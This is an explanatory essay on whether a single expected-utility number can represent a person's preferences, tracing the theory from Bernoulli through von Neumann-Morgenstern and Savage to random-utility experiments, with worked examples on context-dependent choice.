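# Expected Utility and Preference Distributions: Can a Single Utility Number Capture What a Person Wants?

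## The question and the ideas needed to follow it

Expected utility theory is the prevailing account of rational choice under uncertainty. Economists and philosophers use it to compare options whose results nobody can know in advance, such as an investment or a medical treatment. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Normative Theories of Rational Choice* (2022) divides it into three components: a utility function, which gives each outcome a number; a probability for each outcome; and a rule for combining the two. The rule is to multiply each outcome's utility by its probability and add up the results. For a lottery, meaning a list of outcomes x₁, x₂, … with probabilities p₁, p₂, …, the expected utility is

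EU = p₁u(x₁) + p₂u(x₂) + …

A person who follows expected utility theory prefers the option with the highest expected utility. The theory's modern form rests on a 1944 theorem by John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern, who derived the utility numbers from a person's preferences among lotteries.

Critics object that one number per outcome is too little to describe what a person wants. They argue that people's preferences shift with their circumstances and beliefs, so a probability distribution describes those preferences better. The dispute is partly about how people behave and partly about what the mathematics can express.

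### Coffee in the morning, tea in the evening

Suppose a person chooses between coffee and tea every morning and every evening. She picks coffee 90% of the time in the morning and 10% of the time in the evening. If somebody records all her choices but not the time of day, the record shows coffee half the time. She looks indifferent, even though she has a strong preference at both times of day. A host with only this record would serve the drink she wants about half the time, while a host who knew how her choices depend on the time of day could do so 90% of the time.

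An outcome is a way things may turn out for the person choosing, here having coffee or having tea. Context is anything that changes what she chooses or values while the outcome, as described, stays the same, here the time of day. Her beliefs are how likely she thinks various things are, for example that coffee after dinner will keep her awake. Her beliefs can change her choice even when her tastes stay the same. She may enjoy coffee just as much in the evening and refuse it only because she expects to sleep badly. If her host mentions that the coffee is decaffeinated, she may decide to have it.

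The whole pattern fits in a small table.

| | Coffee | Tea | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Morning | 45% | 5% | 50% |
| Evening | 5% | 45% | 50% |
| Total | 50% | 50% | 100% |

The four inner cells are the joint distribution, the probability of each pairing of a time with a drink. A conditional distribution fixes the context first. Given that it is morning, the chance of coffee is 45 out of 50, or 90%. The bottom row is the marginal distribution, which averages the context out:

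P(coffee) = 0.5 × 0.9 + 0.5 × 0.1 = 0.5

Anyone who has the joint distribution can work out the marginal one, but the reverse is impossible, because a person who tossed a coin before every cup would produce the same bottom row. The marginal figure also depends on which occasions are recorded. If three quarters of the entries came from mornings, the share of coffee would be 70%, though the drinker had not changed. A hidden context is one that affected the choices but is missing from the record, as the hour is here.

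### What "preference distribution" can mean

Writers use the phrase for three different objects.

A choice distribution is how often a person or group picks each option, such as coffee on 90% of mornings. An observer can measure it by counting choices.

A utility distribution is a spread of possible utility values for a single outcome. Give tea a utility of 0 throughout, and suppose coffee is worth +4 to the drinker in the morning and −4 in the evening. Over the whole day the utility of coffee then has half its weight on each value, with a mean of 0. Nobody can count these values directly. Researchers have to infer them from choices, and Hudson, Charlin and Frejinger (2026), in *Contextual Preference Distribution Learning*, give a formula for the connection:

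p(z | X) = ∫ p(z | c) p(c | X) dc

The example is drivers choosing routes. X is the context, c is the set of costs a driver attaches to the stretches of road, and z is the route. To apply the formula, we draw a set of costs from p(c | X), assume the driver takes the route with the lowest total cost, and average over many draws. The term p(c | X) is a utility distribution, with costs in place of utilities, and p(z | X) is the resulting choice distribution.

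Inferring utilities from choices is risky. Our coffee drinker may prefer coffee every morning but press the wrong button on the machine one time in ten, or she may really want tea one morning in ten. Her choice distribution would be the same in both cases, even though her utility distribution would differ. Bhatia and Loomes (2017) showed that, in choices between gambles, noise in preferences combined with noise in responses can make someone whose underlying preferences depend only on the average payoff look systematically risk-averse or risk-seeking.

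How much this matters depends on what a preference is. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Decision Theory* (2015) explains that many economists treat preferences as a summary of choice behaviour, while most philosophers take them to be judgments that explain choices. The 90% is a fact about her preferences on the economists' view, but on the philosophers' view it is evidence about them, which slips and moods may distort.

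A target distribution, which comes from a different line of work, specifies how likely the agent wants each outcome to be. *Prior preferences in active inference agents* (Torresan, Kanai and Baltieri, 2025) uses such distributions in active inference, a theory from neuroscience in which an agent chooses actions partly to make the results it expects match the results it prefers. The paper's simulated agents start in one corner of a three-by-three grid and have to reach the opposite corner. Some have a "hard" goal, which puts nearly all the target probability on the final square, while others have a "soft" goal, which spreads it over several squares. The target is separate from the agent's beliefs about where its moves will lead.

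A drinker's target might be 80% coffee and 20% tea. If matching that target were her only aim, a machine that served tea every fifth time would suit her better than one that always served coffee. In expected utility theory, however, a person who ranks coffee above tea does best when she is certain to get coffee.

The figure of 50% for coffee can describe a choice distribution, meaning the person chose coffee half the time in the past, or a target distribution, meaning the person wants to end up with coffee half the time. It can also mean there is a 50% chance that coffee's utility is positive. The case against a single utility number depends on which of these meanings its proponent intends.

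### The argument in four steps

The case runs as follows.

1. What people choose varies with context and with belief.
2. A fixed utility function, with one number per outcome, ignores this variation.
3. A probability distribution keeps it.
4. Taking the mean of that distribution discards the spread, and the spread matters to anyone who dislikes risk.

Hudson and colleagues make nearly the whole argument. They write that preferences differ between people and contexts, that existing methods mostly produce point estimates or miss how preferences shift, and that measuring risk requires a distribution.

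There is strong empirical evidence that people's choices vary. Strzalecki (2025), in *Random Utility*, starts from the observation that choices are random in psychology and economics experiments. Context also affects choices. In *Predicting Hunger* (1998), Read and van Leeuwen offered people at work a free snack to be delivered a week later. Some chose after lunch and others in the late afternoon, when most people are hungrier. The researchers varied the delivery time separately. For the same delivery time, those who chose in the late afternoon were more likely to ask for something unhealthy, such as a Mars bar instead of an apple.

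Whether a fixed utility function *ignores* such variation is a conceptual question, and belief and context need separate treatment. Expected utility theory already represents beliefs as probabilities. Suppose the drinker assigns a utility of 10 to coffee followed by sound sleep, 6 to tea followed by sound sleep, and 0 to coffee followed by a bad night, and that tea never disturbs her. If p is her probability that coffee will keep her awake, coffee has an expected utility of 10 × (1 − p), which is higher than tea's whenever p is below 0.4. In the morning, when p is 0.05, coffee scores 9.5 and she chooses it. In the evening, when p is 0.7, coffee scores 3 and she chooses tea, although her utilities haven't changed. But this model predicts that she will have coffee every morning and never in the evening, so it doesn't explain why one cup in every ten is different.

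A defender of the theory can redescribe the outcomes. The philosopher John Broome does this with a related puzzle, in which a buyer compares cars by speed, safety or looks depending on which two are side by side. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Broome holds that if the setting changes how the chooser sees an option, the setting belongs in the option's description. "Coffee in the morning" and "coffee in the evening" then become two outcomes, each with its own utility number, and the conflict disappears.

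That works well for drinks but less well for snacks, because an apple next Tuesday at four is the same apple whether the worker ordered it hungry or full. A theorist could still include the time of ordering in the outcome, but if any detail can be added, the theory can fit almost any behaviour and rules out very little.

The claim that a distribution keeps the variation is mathematical, and it holds only for the right distribution. The joint distribution and the two conditional distributions keep the link between hour and drink, but the marginal distribution loses it. A pooled utility distribution, half at +4 and half at −4, shows that the drinker's preference varies but not that it depends on the hour. If the context was never recorded, switching from a number to a distribution does not recover it.

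It is easy to see that a mean discards spread, but harder to see which quantity's spread is being discarded. Kuhn (2025), in *Addressing the Subsumption Thesis*, gives the example of a paraglider who can try for a summit of 1 kilometre with a 60% chance of reaching it, or one of 1.5 kilometres with a 40% chance. Failure in either case means ending up in a chasm, at height zero. The average height is 0.6 kilometres for both, so somebody who looked only at average height would be indifferent. A risk-averse person, one who prefers a sure amount to a gamble with the same average, would choose the lower mountain. Expected utility theory can accommodate that preference with a utility function that rises more and more slowly with height. If utility is the square root of height, the lower mountain scores 0.60 and the higher one 0.49. Averaging utilities therefore retains at least some of the information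 about risk that averaging heights loses here.

The objection must therefore concern a spread of utilities. Suppose a host must order the drinks in advance without knowing the hour. For this guest, coffee is worth +4 or −4 with equal chances. For another guest, who never cares either way, it is worth 0. Both means are 0, but only ordering coffee for the first guest is a gamble. The question is whether this gives the host a reason to treat the two guests differently. One answer is that it does not, because the utility numbers, properly measured, already include any dislike of gambles. The other is that a reasonable person may care about the spread of utilities as well as their mean. This disagreement is conceptual, but experiments can test whether people do in fact care about the spread.

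Hudson and colleagues tested the practical effect of relying on mean preferences in a simulated ride-sharing service, where the platform assigns drivers to riders and the drivers choose their own routes. They measured "post-decision surprise", the squared gap between the platform's predicted average cost and the average cost under the drivers' true preferences. Their method, which learns a distribution for each context, cut this surprise by a factor of between 2.4 and 114 compared with a planner who knew the drivers' mean preferences exactly but ignored risk. The data were artificial, but the experiment is good evidence that mean preferences can forecast behaviour badly. It does not show whether drivers should care about the spread of their own utilities, because the measure compares two averages and the risk falls on the platform, which does not know what the drivers want.

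### Describing, advising and measuring welfare

People build models of preference for different purposes. In *Descriptive, Normative, and Prescriptive Interactions in Decision Making* (1988), Bell, Raiffa and Tversky proposed a separate test for each of three roles, and pointed out that an argument against a model in one role need not count against it in another. A descriptive model should match the choices people make, a normative model should be an acceptable ideal of rational choice, and a prescriptive model should help real people choose better. Advice is prescriptive, and it draws on both the logic of normative theories and the findings of descriptive studies about real choices.

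One example is a study that asked 238 patients, 491 graduate students and 424 physicians to choose between two lung cancer treatments. Under treatment A, 10 people in 100 die during treatment and 38 are alive after five years. Under treatment B, nobody dies during treatment, but only 26 are alive after five years. 61% of participants chose B when the researchers gave the figures as deaths, and 37% chose it when they gave the same figures as survivors.

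A forecaster needs a model that yields both percentages, such as a choice distribution conditional on the wording. That distribution is of little use to a patient who asks which treatment to have. An adviser might show the patient both versions. The researchers did this with some participants, whose answers were then closer to those of the group that had seen the outcomes described as deaths. Most people who learned that their answers were inconsistent were inclined to change one, but were unsure which.

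To measure welfare, an analyst also has to decide which choices reflect a person's interests. Infante, Lecouteux and Sugden (2016), in *Preference purification and the inner rational agent*, discuss an experiment with coffee mugs. Students deciding whether to sell a mug they already had valued it at a median of $7.12, while students choosing between a mug and money valued it at a median of $3.12. Both groups could leave with the same things, so the gap looks irrational. But as Infante and colleagues observe, this does not show whether the first figure is too high or the second too low. A welfare economist could average the two to get a single number, $5.12, but would have no argument for using it.

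In an easier case, some energy suppliers sell the same electricity at different tariffs, and customers often fail to find the cheapest. We can fairly assume that everyone would rather pay less. A model with that one fixed preference predicts these customers' choices poorly, but it sensibly measures what their mistakes cost them.

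## 1738 to 1954: how one number came to represent preferences

Before 1738, mathematicians valued a gamble by its average payout. They multiplied each possible gain by the number of equally likely cases that produced it, added up the results and divided by the total number of cases. The answer was the same for every gambler, rich or poor.

In 1713 Nicolaus Bernoulli of Basel thought of a game for which this rule gives an absurd answer. Gabriel Cramer, a mathematician from Geneva, simplified it in 1728. Peter tosses a coin until it lands heads. He pays Paul 1 ducat if that happens on the first toss, 2 ducats on the second, 4 on the third, and so on, doubling each time. The first heads comes on toss n with probability 1/2ⁿ, and the prize is then 2ⁿ⁻¹ ducats, so Paul's average payout is

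½ × 1 + ¼ × 2 + ⅛ × 4 + … = ½ + ½ + ½ + …

This sum grows without limit. The old rule implies that Paul should refuse to sell his place in the game at any price, but Nicolaus thought any reasonable man would gladly sell it for 20 ducats. Philosophers call this the St. Petersburg paradox, after the journal in which Nicolaus's cousin Daniel published a solution.

Daniel Bernoulli's *Exposition of a New Theory on the Measurement of Risk*, published in Latin in 1738 and in English in 1954, distinguishes the price of a thing, which is the same for everyone, from its utility, which depends on the circumstances of the person who gets it. Suppose a very poor man has a lottery ticket with an even chance of paying 20,000 ducats or nothing. Bernoulli thought the poor man would be wise to sell it for 9,000 ducats, although its average payout is 10,000, and that a rich man would be foolish not to buy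 it at that price. Both can gain from the sale because a thousand ducats have more utility for the poor man than for the rich one.

To turn this into a formula, Bernoulli assumed that a small gain adds utility in inverse proportion to the wealth a person already has. If wealth x grows by dx, utility grows by b dx/x, where b is a constant. Adding up these small steps gives a logarithm:

u(x) = b log x + constant

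Every doubling of wealth then adds the same amount of utility, whether from 100 ducats to 200 or from 1,000 to 2,000. To value a gamble, Bernoulli averaged the utilities of the possible final fortunes and looked up the fortune that has this average utility. For a player who starts with a ducats, the coin game is worth

(a + 1)^½ × (a + 2)^¼ × (a + 4)^⅛ × … − a

This comes to exactly 2 ducats for a player who owns nothing, about 3 for one who owns 10, about 4 for one who owns 100 and about 6 for one who owns 1,000.

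Cramer had reached a similar solution ten years earlier. He supposed that utility might rise with the square root of money, which puts the value of the game at about 2.9 ducats. Both curves flatten as wealth grows, and nothing in the puzzle favours one over the other, so the logarithm was a guess about how people value money.

A flattening utility curve does not fully resolve the paradox. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The St. Petersburg Paradox* explains that prizes can grow fast enough to cancel the flattening, and credits this point to Karl Menger in 1934. For example, if the prize for a first heads on toss n is worth 2ⁿ units of *utility*, the average utility is infinite. One solution, proposed by Kenneth Arrow, is to assume that utility has an upper limit.

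Bernoulli's utility always depended on context, since wealth is part of a person's circumstances. He also knew that other circumstances mattered. He wrote that a rich prisoner who has 2,000 ducats and needs 2,000 more to buy his freedom may value a gain of 2,000 ducats more than a poorer man would, but he set such cases aside as very rare. Nicolaus accepted the theory for a man weighing up his own prospects, but thought the case was different for a judge who had to value somebody else's prospects fairly.

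### A scale built from preferences

Bernoulli assumed that people have utilities and ought to average them. His only argument for averaging was that it gave sensible results. According to Moscati's *The History and Methodology of Expected Utility*, expected utility theory began to regain support in the mid-1940s, when von Neumann and Morgenstern proposed a new version based on preferences.

Expected utility theory requires a measure of how far apart outcomes are, as well as their order. In an example from the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, a walker has to decide whether to carry an umbrella when the chance of rain is 60%. She would most like to stay dry without an umbrella, then to stay dry with one, and would least like to get wet. If these outcomes have utilities of 10, 5 and 0, taking the umbrella has an expected utility of 5 and leaving it has 4, so she should take it. Utilities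 of 8, 4 and 2 keep the same ranking, but taking the umbrella then has an expected utility of 4 and leaving it has 4.4, so she should leave it.

Von Neumann and Morgenstern obtained the distances from preferences among lotteries. A ≽ B means that a person finds lottery A at least as good as lottery B, and A ~ B means that she finds them equally good. The lottery pA + (1 − p)C gives her A with probability p and C otherwise. A, B and C may be single outcomes or lotteries. Their theorem requires four axioms.

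1. **Completeness.** For any A and B, either A ≽ B or B ≽ A, or both. She can compare any two lotteries.
2. **Transitivity.** If A ≽ B and B ≽ C, then A ≽ C. Her ranking has no loops.
3. **Continuity.** If A ≽ B ≽ C, there is a probability p for which pA + (1 − p)C ~ B. Some mixture of the best and worst of three lotteries is exactly as good as the middle one.
4. **Independence.** For any C, and any p above 0 and below 1, A ≽ B if and only if pA + (1 − p)C ≽ pB + (1 − p)C. Mixing two lotteries with the same third lottery, in the same proportion, does not change which she prefers.

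An economist who treats preferences as a summary of choices can assume completeness almost automatically, because a person who has to choose will choose something. But if preferences are judgments, she may have no view about which of two very different options is better. A theorist who drops the completeness axiom may need several utility functions to describe her, and one option then counts as better only when all of them rank it higher.

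The usual defence of transitivity is that someone who violates it can lose money. Someone who finds B at least as good as A, and C at least as good as B, but strictly prefers A to C, should be willing to swap A for B, swap B for C, and then pay to get A back, which leaves her with A again but less money.

Continuity rules out outcomes so bad that no chance of them, however small, is acceptable. Many people would say they would never risk their lives for $10, but as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy points out, the same people would presumably cross a street to pick up a $10 bill, which carries a small risk of death.

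Independence means that if our coffee drinker prefers coffee to tea, she must also prefer a coin flip between coffee and water to a coin flip between tea and water. Critics have objected to this axiom more than any other since Maurice Allais challenged it in 1953. Von Neumann and Morgenstern never stated it, but they built it in by treating equally good lotteries as interchangeable. Fishburn and Wakker (1995), in *The Invention of the Independence Condition for Preferences*, describe the great confusion this omission caused. Jacob Marschak and John Nash published the condition in 1950, and Edmond Malinvaud explained in 1952 how it was hidden in the original axioms.

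The proof constructs the utility function directly. Li (2025), in *From Axioms to Algorithms*, presents it for a finite set of outcomes, which guarantees that there is a best outcome b and a worst outcome w. If she is indifferent among all the outcomes, every utility can be zero. Otherwise we set u(b) = 1 and u(w) = 0. For any other outcome x, continuity supplies a chance of b, with w as the alternative, that makes the gamble exactly as good as having x for sure. Independence ensures that only one chance will do, because it implies that a higher chance of the better outcome is always preferable. We call this chance u(x), so that

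x ~ u(x)b + (1 − u(x))w

Researchers call this a standard gamble, and they can use it to measure a person's utilities. Suppose the coffee drinker's best outcome is coffee followed by sound sleep and her worst is coffee followed by a bad night. We offer her either tea and sound sleep for certain or a gamble between the other two. If she takes the gamble when the chance of sound sleep is 70%, refuses it at 50%, and can't choose at 60%, then tea followed by sound sleep has a utility of 0.6.

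The remaining step is to show that she ranks all lotteries by their average utility. Consider a lottery that gives her a 30% chance of coffee and sound sleep, a 50% chance of tea and sound sleep, and a 20% chance of coffee and a bad night. Independence allows us to replace the tea with the gamble she finds equally good. She now faces only her best and worst outcomes, and her total chance of the best one is

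0.3 + 0.5 × 0.6 = 0.6

This is also the lottery's expected utility. The same replacement works for any lottery. If outcome xᵢ has probability pᵢ, the lottery is as good as a gamble that yields b with probability p₁u(x₁) + p₂u(x₂) + … and w otherwise. Since she prefers whichever gamble has the higher chance of b, she prefers whichever lottery has the higher expected utility. In this example, she would be indifferent between the lottery and a certain cup of tea followed by sound sleep.

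The axioms therefore imply the averaging that Bernoulli assumed. The converse also holds, so if a person's preferences violate any of the four axioms, no utility function can represent them in this way.

### How to read the numbers

The values 0 and 1 for the worst and best outcomes were arbitrary. Suppose another function v represents the same preferences. Because x is as good as its standard gamble, v must give both the same value:

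v(x) = u(x)v(b) + (1 − u(x))v(w) = v(w) + [v(b) − v(w)] × u(x)

So v is u multiplied by a positive number, plus a constant. Any such change leaves the ranking of lotteries unchanged, just as converting from Celsius to Fahrenheit never makes a cold day warmer than a hot one. The coffee drinker's earlier utilities of 10, 6 and 0 are 1, 0.6 and 0 on a different scale.

So we can't use these numbers to say that one outcome is twice as good as another. If we add 10 to each of her utilities, they become 20, 16 and 10, and the best outcome is no longer infinitely many times as good as the worst. But we can compare differences between utilities. The step from a bad night to tea is one and a half times as large as the step from tea to coffee with sound sleep, on this scale and every other that represents her preferences by expected utility.

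Even that comparison describes her preferences among gambles, not her pleasure. Jeremy Bentham and other classical utilitarians used "utility" to mean pleasure or happiness, but most decision theorists now use it for a measure of preference. A parent who would die to save a child assigns more utility to the child's survival than to their own, regardless of how much pleasure that choice brings them.

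The theorem implies that a person whose preferences satisfy the axioms chooses *as if* she were maximising her average utility. It does not imply that she works out utilities before choosing. Nor can the utilities explain why she prefers tea to a bad night, since the number for tea only records which gambles she would accept in exchange for it.

Comparing two people's utilities requires more than their preferences. Suppose two travellers both rank Cardiff above Bangkok and Bangkok above Amsterdam, and both find Bangkok exactly as good as a 75% chance of Cardiff and a 25% chance of Amsterdam. On a scale where Amsterdam is 0 and Cardiff is 1, Bangkok has a utility of 0.75 for each of them. But one traveller may long to see Cardiff, while the other may just dislike it less than the other two cities. If only one of them can go to Cardiff, we can't tell from their utilities who would gain more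 from it.

A similar difficulty arises for one person in two contexts. If we measure the drinker's utilities in the morning and again in the evening, we get two scales, each with its own arbitrary unit. Coffee was worth +4 in the morning and −4 in the evening, with tea at 0 both times, so the mean was 0. Doubling the morning scale changes none of her morning preferences, but it raises the mean to +2. Unlike the two travellers, she can compare lotteries that mix the occasions. She can tell us whether she would accept an even chance of getting the wrong drink this evening to be sure of the right one tomorrow morning. Her answers to such questions would put both occasions on a single scale, with "coffee in the morning" and "coffee in the evening" as separate outcomes.

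The theorem assumes a single, fixed set of preferences. It does not imply that a person will have the same preferences tomorrow, or when the question is worded differently.

### Averaging utility is not averaging money

A person who maximises expected utility is indifferent to financial risk only if her utility rises in a straight line with money. She is risk-averse, like the paraglider, if her utility function is concave, meaning that it rises less and less steeply.

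The reason is a result called Jensen's inequality. Let X be her uncertain final wealth and μ its mean, and draw the straight line that touches the utility curve at μ. A concave curve never rises above such a line, so for every possible level of wealth x,

u(x) ≤ u(μ) + u′(μ)(x − μ)

where u′(μ) is the slope of the curve at μ. Now take the average of both sides over all the possible values of X. The average of x − μ is zero, because μ is the mean, and what remains is

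E[u(X)] ≤ u(μ)

The gamble's expected utility is at most the utility of receiving its average payout, μ, for certain. The certainty equivalent is the sure amount c that she values as much as the gamble, so u(c) = E[u(X)]. If utility always increases with wealth, c can't be higher than μ.

Suppose a person with logarithmic utility has a wealth of 1,000, and somebody offers her an even chance of gaining 1,000 or losing 500. She would end up with either 2,000 or 500, and her mean wealth would be 1,250. Her expected utility is

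½ log 2,000 + ½ log 500 = log √(2,000 × 500) = log 1,000

Her certainty equivalent is 1,000, which is what she already has, so she is indifferent between taking the gamble and leaving it, even though it would raise her average wealth by 250. If she started with 10,000, her certainty equivalent would be about 10,223 and she would accept the gamble. If she started with 600, it would be 400 and she would pay up to 200 to avoid the gamble.

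The spread of the gamble matters as well as its mean. If the two possible results were 1,500 and 1,000, the mean would still be 1,250, but the certainty equivalent would rise from 1,000 to about 1,225. For logarithmic utility and moderate risks there is a convenient approximation,

c ≈ μ − σ²/(2μ)

where σ² is the variance, the average squared distance from the mean. For the gamble between 2,000 and 500 the variance is 562,500, so the formula gives 1,025, which is close to the exact answer.

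Bernoulli drew practical advice from the same reasoning. He imagined a merchant with goods worth 4,000 ducats at home and 8,000 abroad, which had to be shipped home when one ship in ten was lost. On average, 7,200 ducats' worth of the foreign goods will arrive, however the merchant divides them among ships. By Bernoulli's rule, the foreign goods are worth 6,751 ducats to him if he loads them all on one ship and 7,033 if he splits them equally between two. The theory also explains how insurance can benefit both sides. For a cargo worth 10,000 rubles with a 5% chance of loss, the average loss is 500. Bernoulli calculated that a merchant should still pay a premium of 800 if he has less than about 5,043 rubles besides the cargo, and that an insurer with more than about 14,243 should be happy to accept it. When possible gains and losses are tiny compared with a person's wealth, the curve is almost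 straight and the certainty equivalent is almost the average payout, a result that later became a problem for the theory.

The theory does ignore any further spread in the *utilities*. With logarithmic utility, a guaranteed 1,000 and an even chance of 2,000 or 500 count as equally good, although only the gamble's utility is uncertain.

Whether this omission matters depends partly on how the utilities were obtained. Bernoulli assumed what money is worth to people and then applied that assumption to gambles. A critic can accept his utility curve and still ask why a cautious person should care only about her average utility. Von Neumann and Morgenstern derived the curve from the gambles a person is willing to accept, so it already reflects her caution. A critic who objects to averaging these utilities has to reject one of their axioms, and independence is the obvious candidate.

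### Probabilities from preferences

Von Neumann and Morgenstern's lotteries have known probabilities, as roulette wheels do. A mountaineer deciding whether to attempt a summit has no known probabilities for the weather, so she has to rely on her own beliefs. In 1954 the statistician Leonard Savage showed how to derive both her utilities and her probabilities from her preferences. The philosopher Frank Ramsey had sketched a similar result in 1926 but never gave a full proof.

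Savage described the world with a set of states, such as rain and no rain, that the person cannot control. An act assigns an outcome to every state. Going for a stroll without an umbrella, for example, gives a miserable wet stroll if it rains and a very comfortable one if it does not. Savage's theorem is that if her preferences among acts satisfy his axioms, there is exactly one probability function P, and a utility function u that is unique apart from its scale and zero point, such that she ranks every act f by

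U(f) = P(s₁)u(f(s₁)) + P(s₂)u(f(s₂)) + …

where f(s) is the outcome of f in state s.

A person's preferences between bets can reveal her beliefs. Suppose we offer her a choice between a prize if it rains tomorrow and the same prize if a coin lands heads. If she would rather bet on rain, she thinks rain is more likely than heads. To get a number, we need finer comparisons. Ten tosses of a coin have 1,024 possible sequences. If she thinks they are all equally likely, we can ask whether she would rather bet on rain or on a list of 600 of them, then lengthen or shorten the list until she is nearly indifferent. If that happens at about 717 sequences, her probability of rain is about 70%. One of Savage's axioms guarantees that events this fine are always available.

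Another axiom, the sure-thing principle, plays much the same role as independence. When two acts have the same outcome in some state, that outcome must not affect which act she prefers. A further axiom rules out one effect of context by requiring her ranking of outcomes to be the same in every state. Suppose an outcome could have one utility in the rain and another in dry weather. An observer could then halve her probability of rain, double all her utilities in the rain, and make a matching adjustment for dry weather, without changing her ranking of any two acts. An observer who knew only her preferences could therefore not separate her beliefs from her tastes.

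The natural remedy is to include the weather in the outcome, just as we added the hour to the coffee. But Savage also required her to have preferences among every assignment of outcomes to states. These include an act that leads to a miserable wet stroll whether or not it rains, which nobody could perform. The more context we include in the outcomes, the more of these impossible acts she must rank.

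Economists still took up the theory quickly. Moscati (2016), in *How Economists Came to Accept Expected Utility Theory*, says it dominated the study of individual decisions under risk from the early 1950s to 1990. Savage, Marschak and Milton Friedman were among its early supporters, and Paul Samuelson was a severe critic before he accepted it.

### How much a person needs to know about her options

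A person who wants to maximise expected utility needs far fewer probabilities than Savage's method provides. In *Subjective Distributions*, Gilboa and Schmeidler (2004) illustrate this with m urns, each containing balls of up to n colours in unknown proportions. She picks an urn, somebody draws a ball from it, and the colour determines her prize. Savage's method requires her to consider every combination of colours that the m urns could produce. There are nᵐ combinations, and the last probability follows from the others, so she needs nᵐ − 1 probabilities. With ten urns and three colours, that makes 59,048.

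To compare the urns by expected utility, she needs only the proportions of colours in each urn separately, which is m(n − 1) numbers, or 20 in this case. The expected utility of picking urn a is

P(red from a) × u(red) + P(blue from a) × u(blue) + P(green from a) × u(green)

No other urn appears in this formula. Whether a red ball in one urn tends to go with a red ball in another makes no difference, because she will receive the outcome from only one urn. The theory therefore uses only the marginal distribution of each act's outcomes, not the joint distribution of all the acts.

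Gilboa and Schmeidler also showed that these distributions can be inferred from preferences alone. They keep the urns as they are and change the prizes attached to the colours, which avoids asking about impossible acts. Under their main axiom, if she finds urn a at least as good as urn b with one set of prizes, and strictly better with another, she must strictly prefer a when each colour's prize is the sum of its prizes in the two sets. With four further conditions, this implies that every urn has a probability distribution over colours and that she always picks the urn with the highest average prize. However, adding prizes makes sense only if they are already measured in utility, or if she is neutral about risks to money. The method also needs outcomes whose value an experimenter can vary at will, so it doesn't work for outcomes such as death.

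How options vary together matters when a person can combine them. Suppose two investments each offer the earlier gamble, an even chance of gaining 1,000 or losing 500, to an investor with 1,000 and logarithmic utility. If she can buy only one, she doesn't need to know how they are related. If she can put half her stake in each, her certainty equivalent is 1,000 when they always rise and fall together, about 1,118 when they are independent, and 1,250 when one always rises as the other falls. This is consistent with Gilboa and Schmeidler's point, because the mixed investment is a third act with its own distribution of outcomes, and she needs the joint distribution of the other two to work out that distribution.

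The argument also assumes that the description of an outcome includes everything that affects its value. Suppose one host serves the coffee drinker coffee every morning and tea every evening, and another does the reverse. Both serve coffee half the time, so their distributions over drinks are identical. But by the utilities given earlier, she averages +2 with the first host and −2 with the second. To compare the hosts, we need the distribution over combinations of drink and time of day.

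## From 1927: choices that vary, and utility with a random part

Von Neumann, Morgenstern and Savage assumed in their theories that a person's preferences stay the same. Experimental psychologists already knew that people who compare the same two things repeatedly often give different answers. In *A Law of Comparative Judgment* (1927), the American psychologist Louis Leon Thurstone showed how to turn that inconsistency into a measurement.

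One of Thurstone's examples is a judge who looks at pairs of handwriting specimens and says which of the two is better. A specimen makes a better impression on some occasions than on others, so Thurstone gave each one a normal distribution, or bell curve, on a scale of perceived excellence. The centre of the curve, S, is the specimen's scale value, and its standard deviation, σ, measures how much the impression fluctuates. In each comparison the judge gets one impression from each distribution and picks the specimen with the higher one. Thurstone's law works back from the choices to the distance between the two centres:

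S₁ − S₂ = x × √(σ₁² + σ₂² − 2rσ₁σ₂)

Here x is the proportion of comparisons the first specimen wins, converted into standard deviations on a normal curve. The correlation between the two impressions is r, which is positive if, say, a judge in a generous mood overrates both specimens. In the simplest case, the impressions are independent and vary equally, so the distance between the specimens is 1.414x in units of σ. A specimen that wins 73% of the time has an x of about 0.61, so it is about 0.87 units above its rival. If each wins half the time, x is zero and they are at the same point on the scale.

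If we read "excellence" as utility, every option has a utility distribution, and the choice distribution follows from comparing draws.

### Measuring utility with poker dice

Mosteller and Nogee (1951), in *An Experimental Measurement of Utility*, applied this idea to gambling. Frederick Mosteller was a statistician and Philip Nogee a doctoral student in psychology. Theirs was the first published experiment to derive utility numbers from bets with real money. Moscati describes the experiment in *Measuring the Economizing Mind in the 1940s and 1950s*. Ten Harvard undergraduates and five Massachusetts National Guardsmen played between February and May 1949, each starting every session with a dollar. The experimenters showed them a poker hand, such as a pair of sixes, and a prize. The players, who knew the odds, could accept or decline the bet. A player who accepted rolled five dice, won the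 prize if the roll beat the hand, and otherwise lost 5 cents.

Mosteller and Nogee set the utility of no change at 0 and the utility of losing 5 cents at −1. If a player is indifferent between refusing the bet and accepting it, with a probability p of winning the prize M, then

p × u(M) + (1 − p) × (−1) = 0, so u(M) = (1 − p)/p

If the dice beat a hand one time in three, the prize that makes a player indifferent has a utility of 2. The experimenters looked for this indifference prize for seven hands, with chances of winning from about 67% to about 1%. For each hand, they varied the prize rather than the odds because people are more used to thinking about money than about probabilities.

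Mosteller and Nogee could not observe indifference directly, because a player either accepted a bet or refused it, and hesitation was hard to interpret. They therefore offered the same bets many times and, following Thurstone, counted a player as indifferent at the prize at which he accepted the bet half the time.

*Risk Aversion as a Perceptual Bias* (Khaw, Li and Woodford, 2017) reproduces one player's results for a bet whose fair prize was 10 cents. He almost never took the bet for the smallest prizes, sometimes took it for middling ones, and almost always took it for the largest. His acceptance rate passed 50% slightly above 10 cents. Khaw and colleagues point out that no utility function fits these results, because under expected utility theory he would refuse every prize below his indifference point and accept every prize above it.

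So Mosteller and Nogee measured a whole choice distribution but used only one point of it to calculate utility. Two players could both accept the same bet half the time when it offers 10.5 cents. One might go from nearly always refusing to nearly always accepting between 10 and 11 cents, while the other makes the same shift between 6 and 15 cents. They would get the same utility for 10.5 cents, though the first player's choices are far easier to predict.

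The experimenters drew utility curves for all but one player, whose choices were too erratic. The students' curves tended to be concave, meaning they avoided risk, and the Guardsmen's convex, meaning they sought it. Mosteller and Nogee then used the curves to predict how the same players would respond to more complicated bets involving two hands. The predictions were "not so good as might be hoped, but their general direction is correct".

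Davidson, Siegel and Suppes (1955), in *Some Experiments and Related Theory on the Measurement of Utility*, raised two problems with interpreting these curves. Nearly every choice was between gambling and not gambling, so a player who enjoyed the game for its own sake would seem to value the prizes more than he did. The calculation also assumed that players believed the stated odds, so it counted one player's superstition as part of his utility for money. He seldom bet against a particular hand, even though he accepted the same prizes or smaller ones against a hand that was harder to beat, and he explained afterwards that the first hand felt unlucky.

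### From random error to the logit rule

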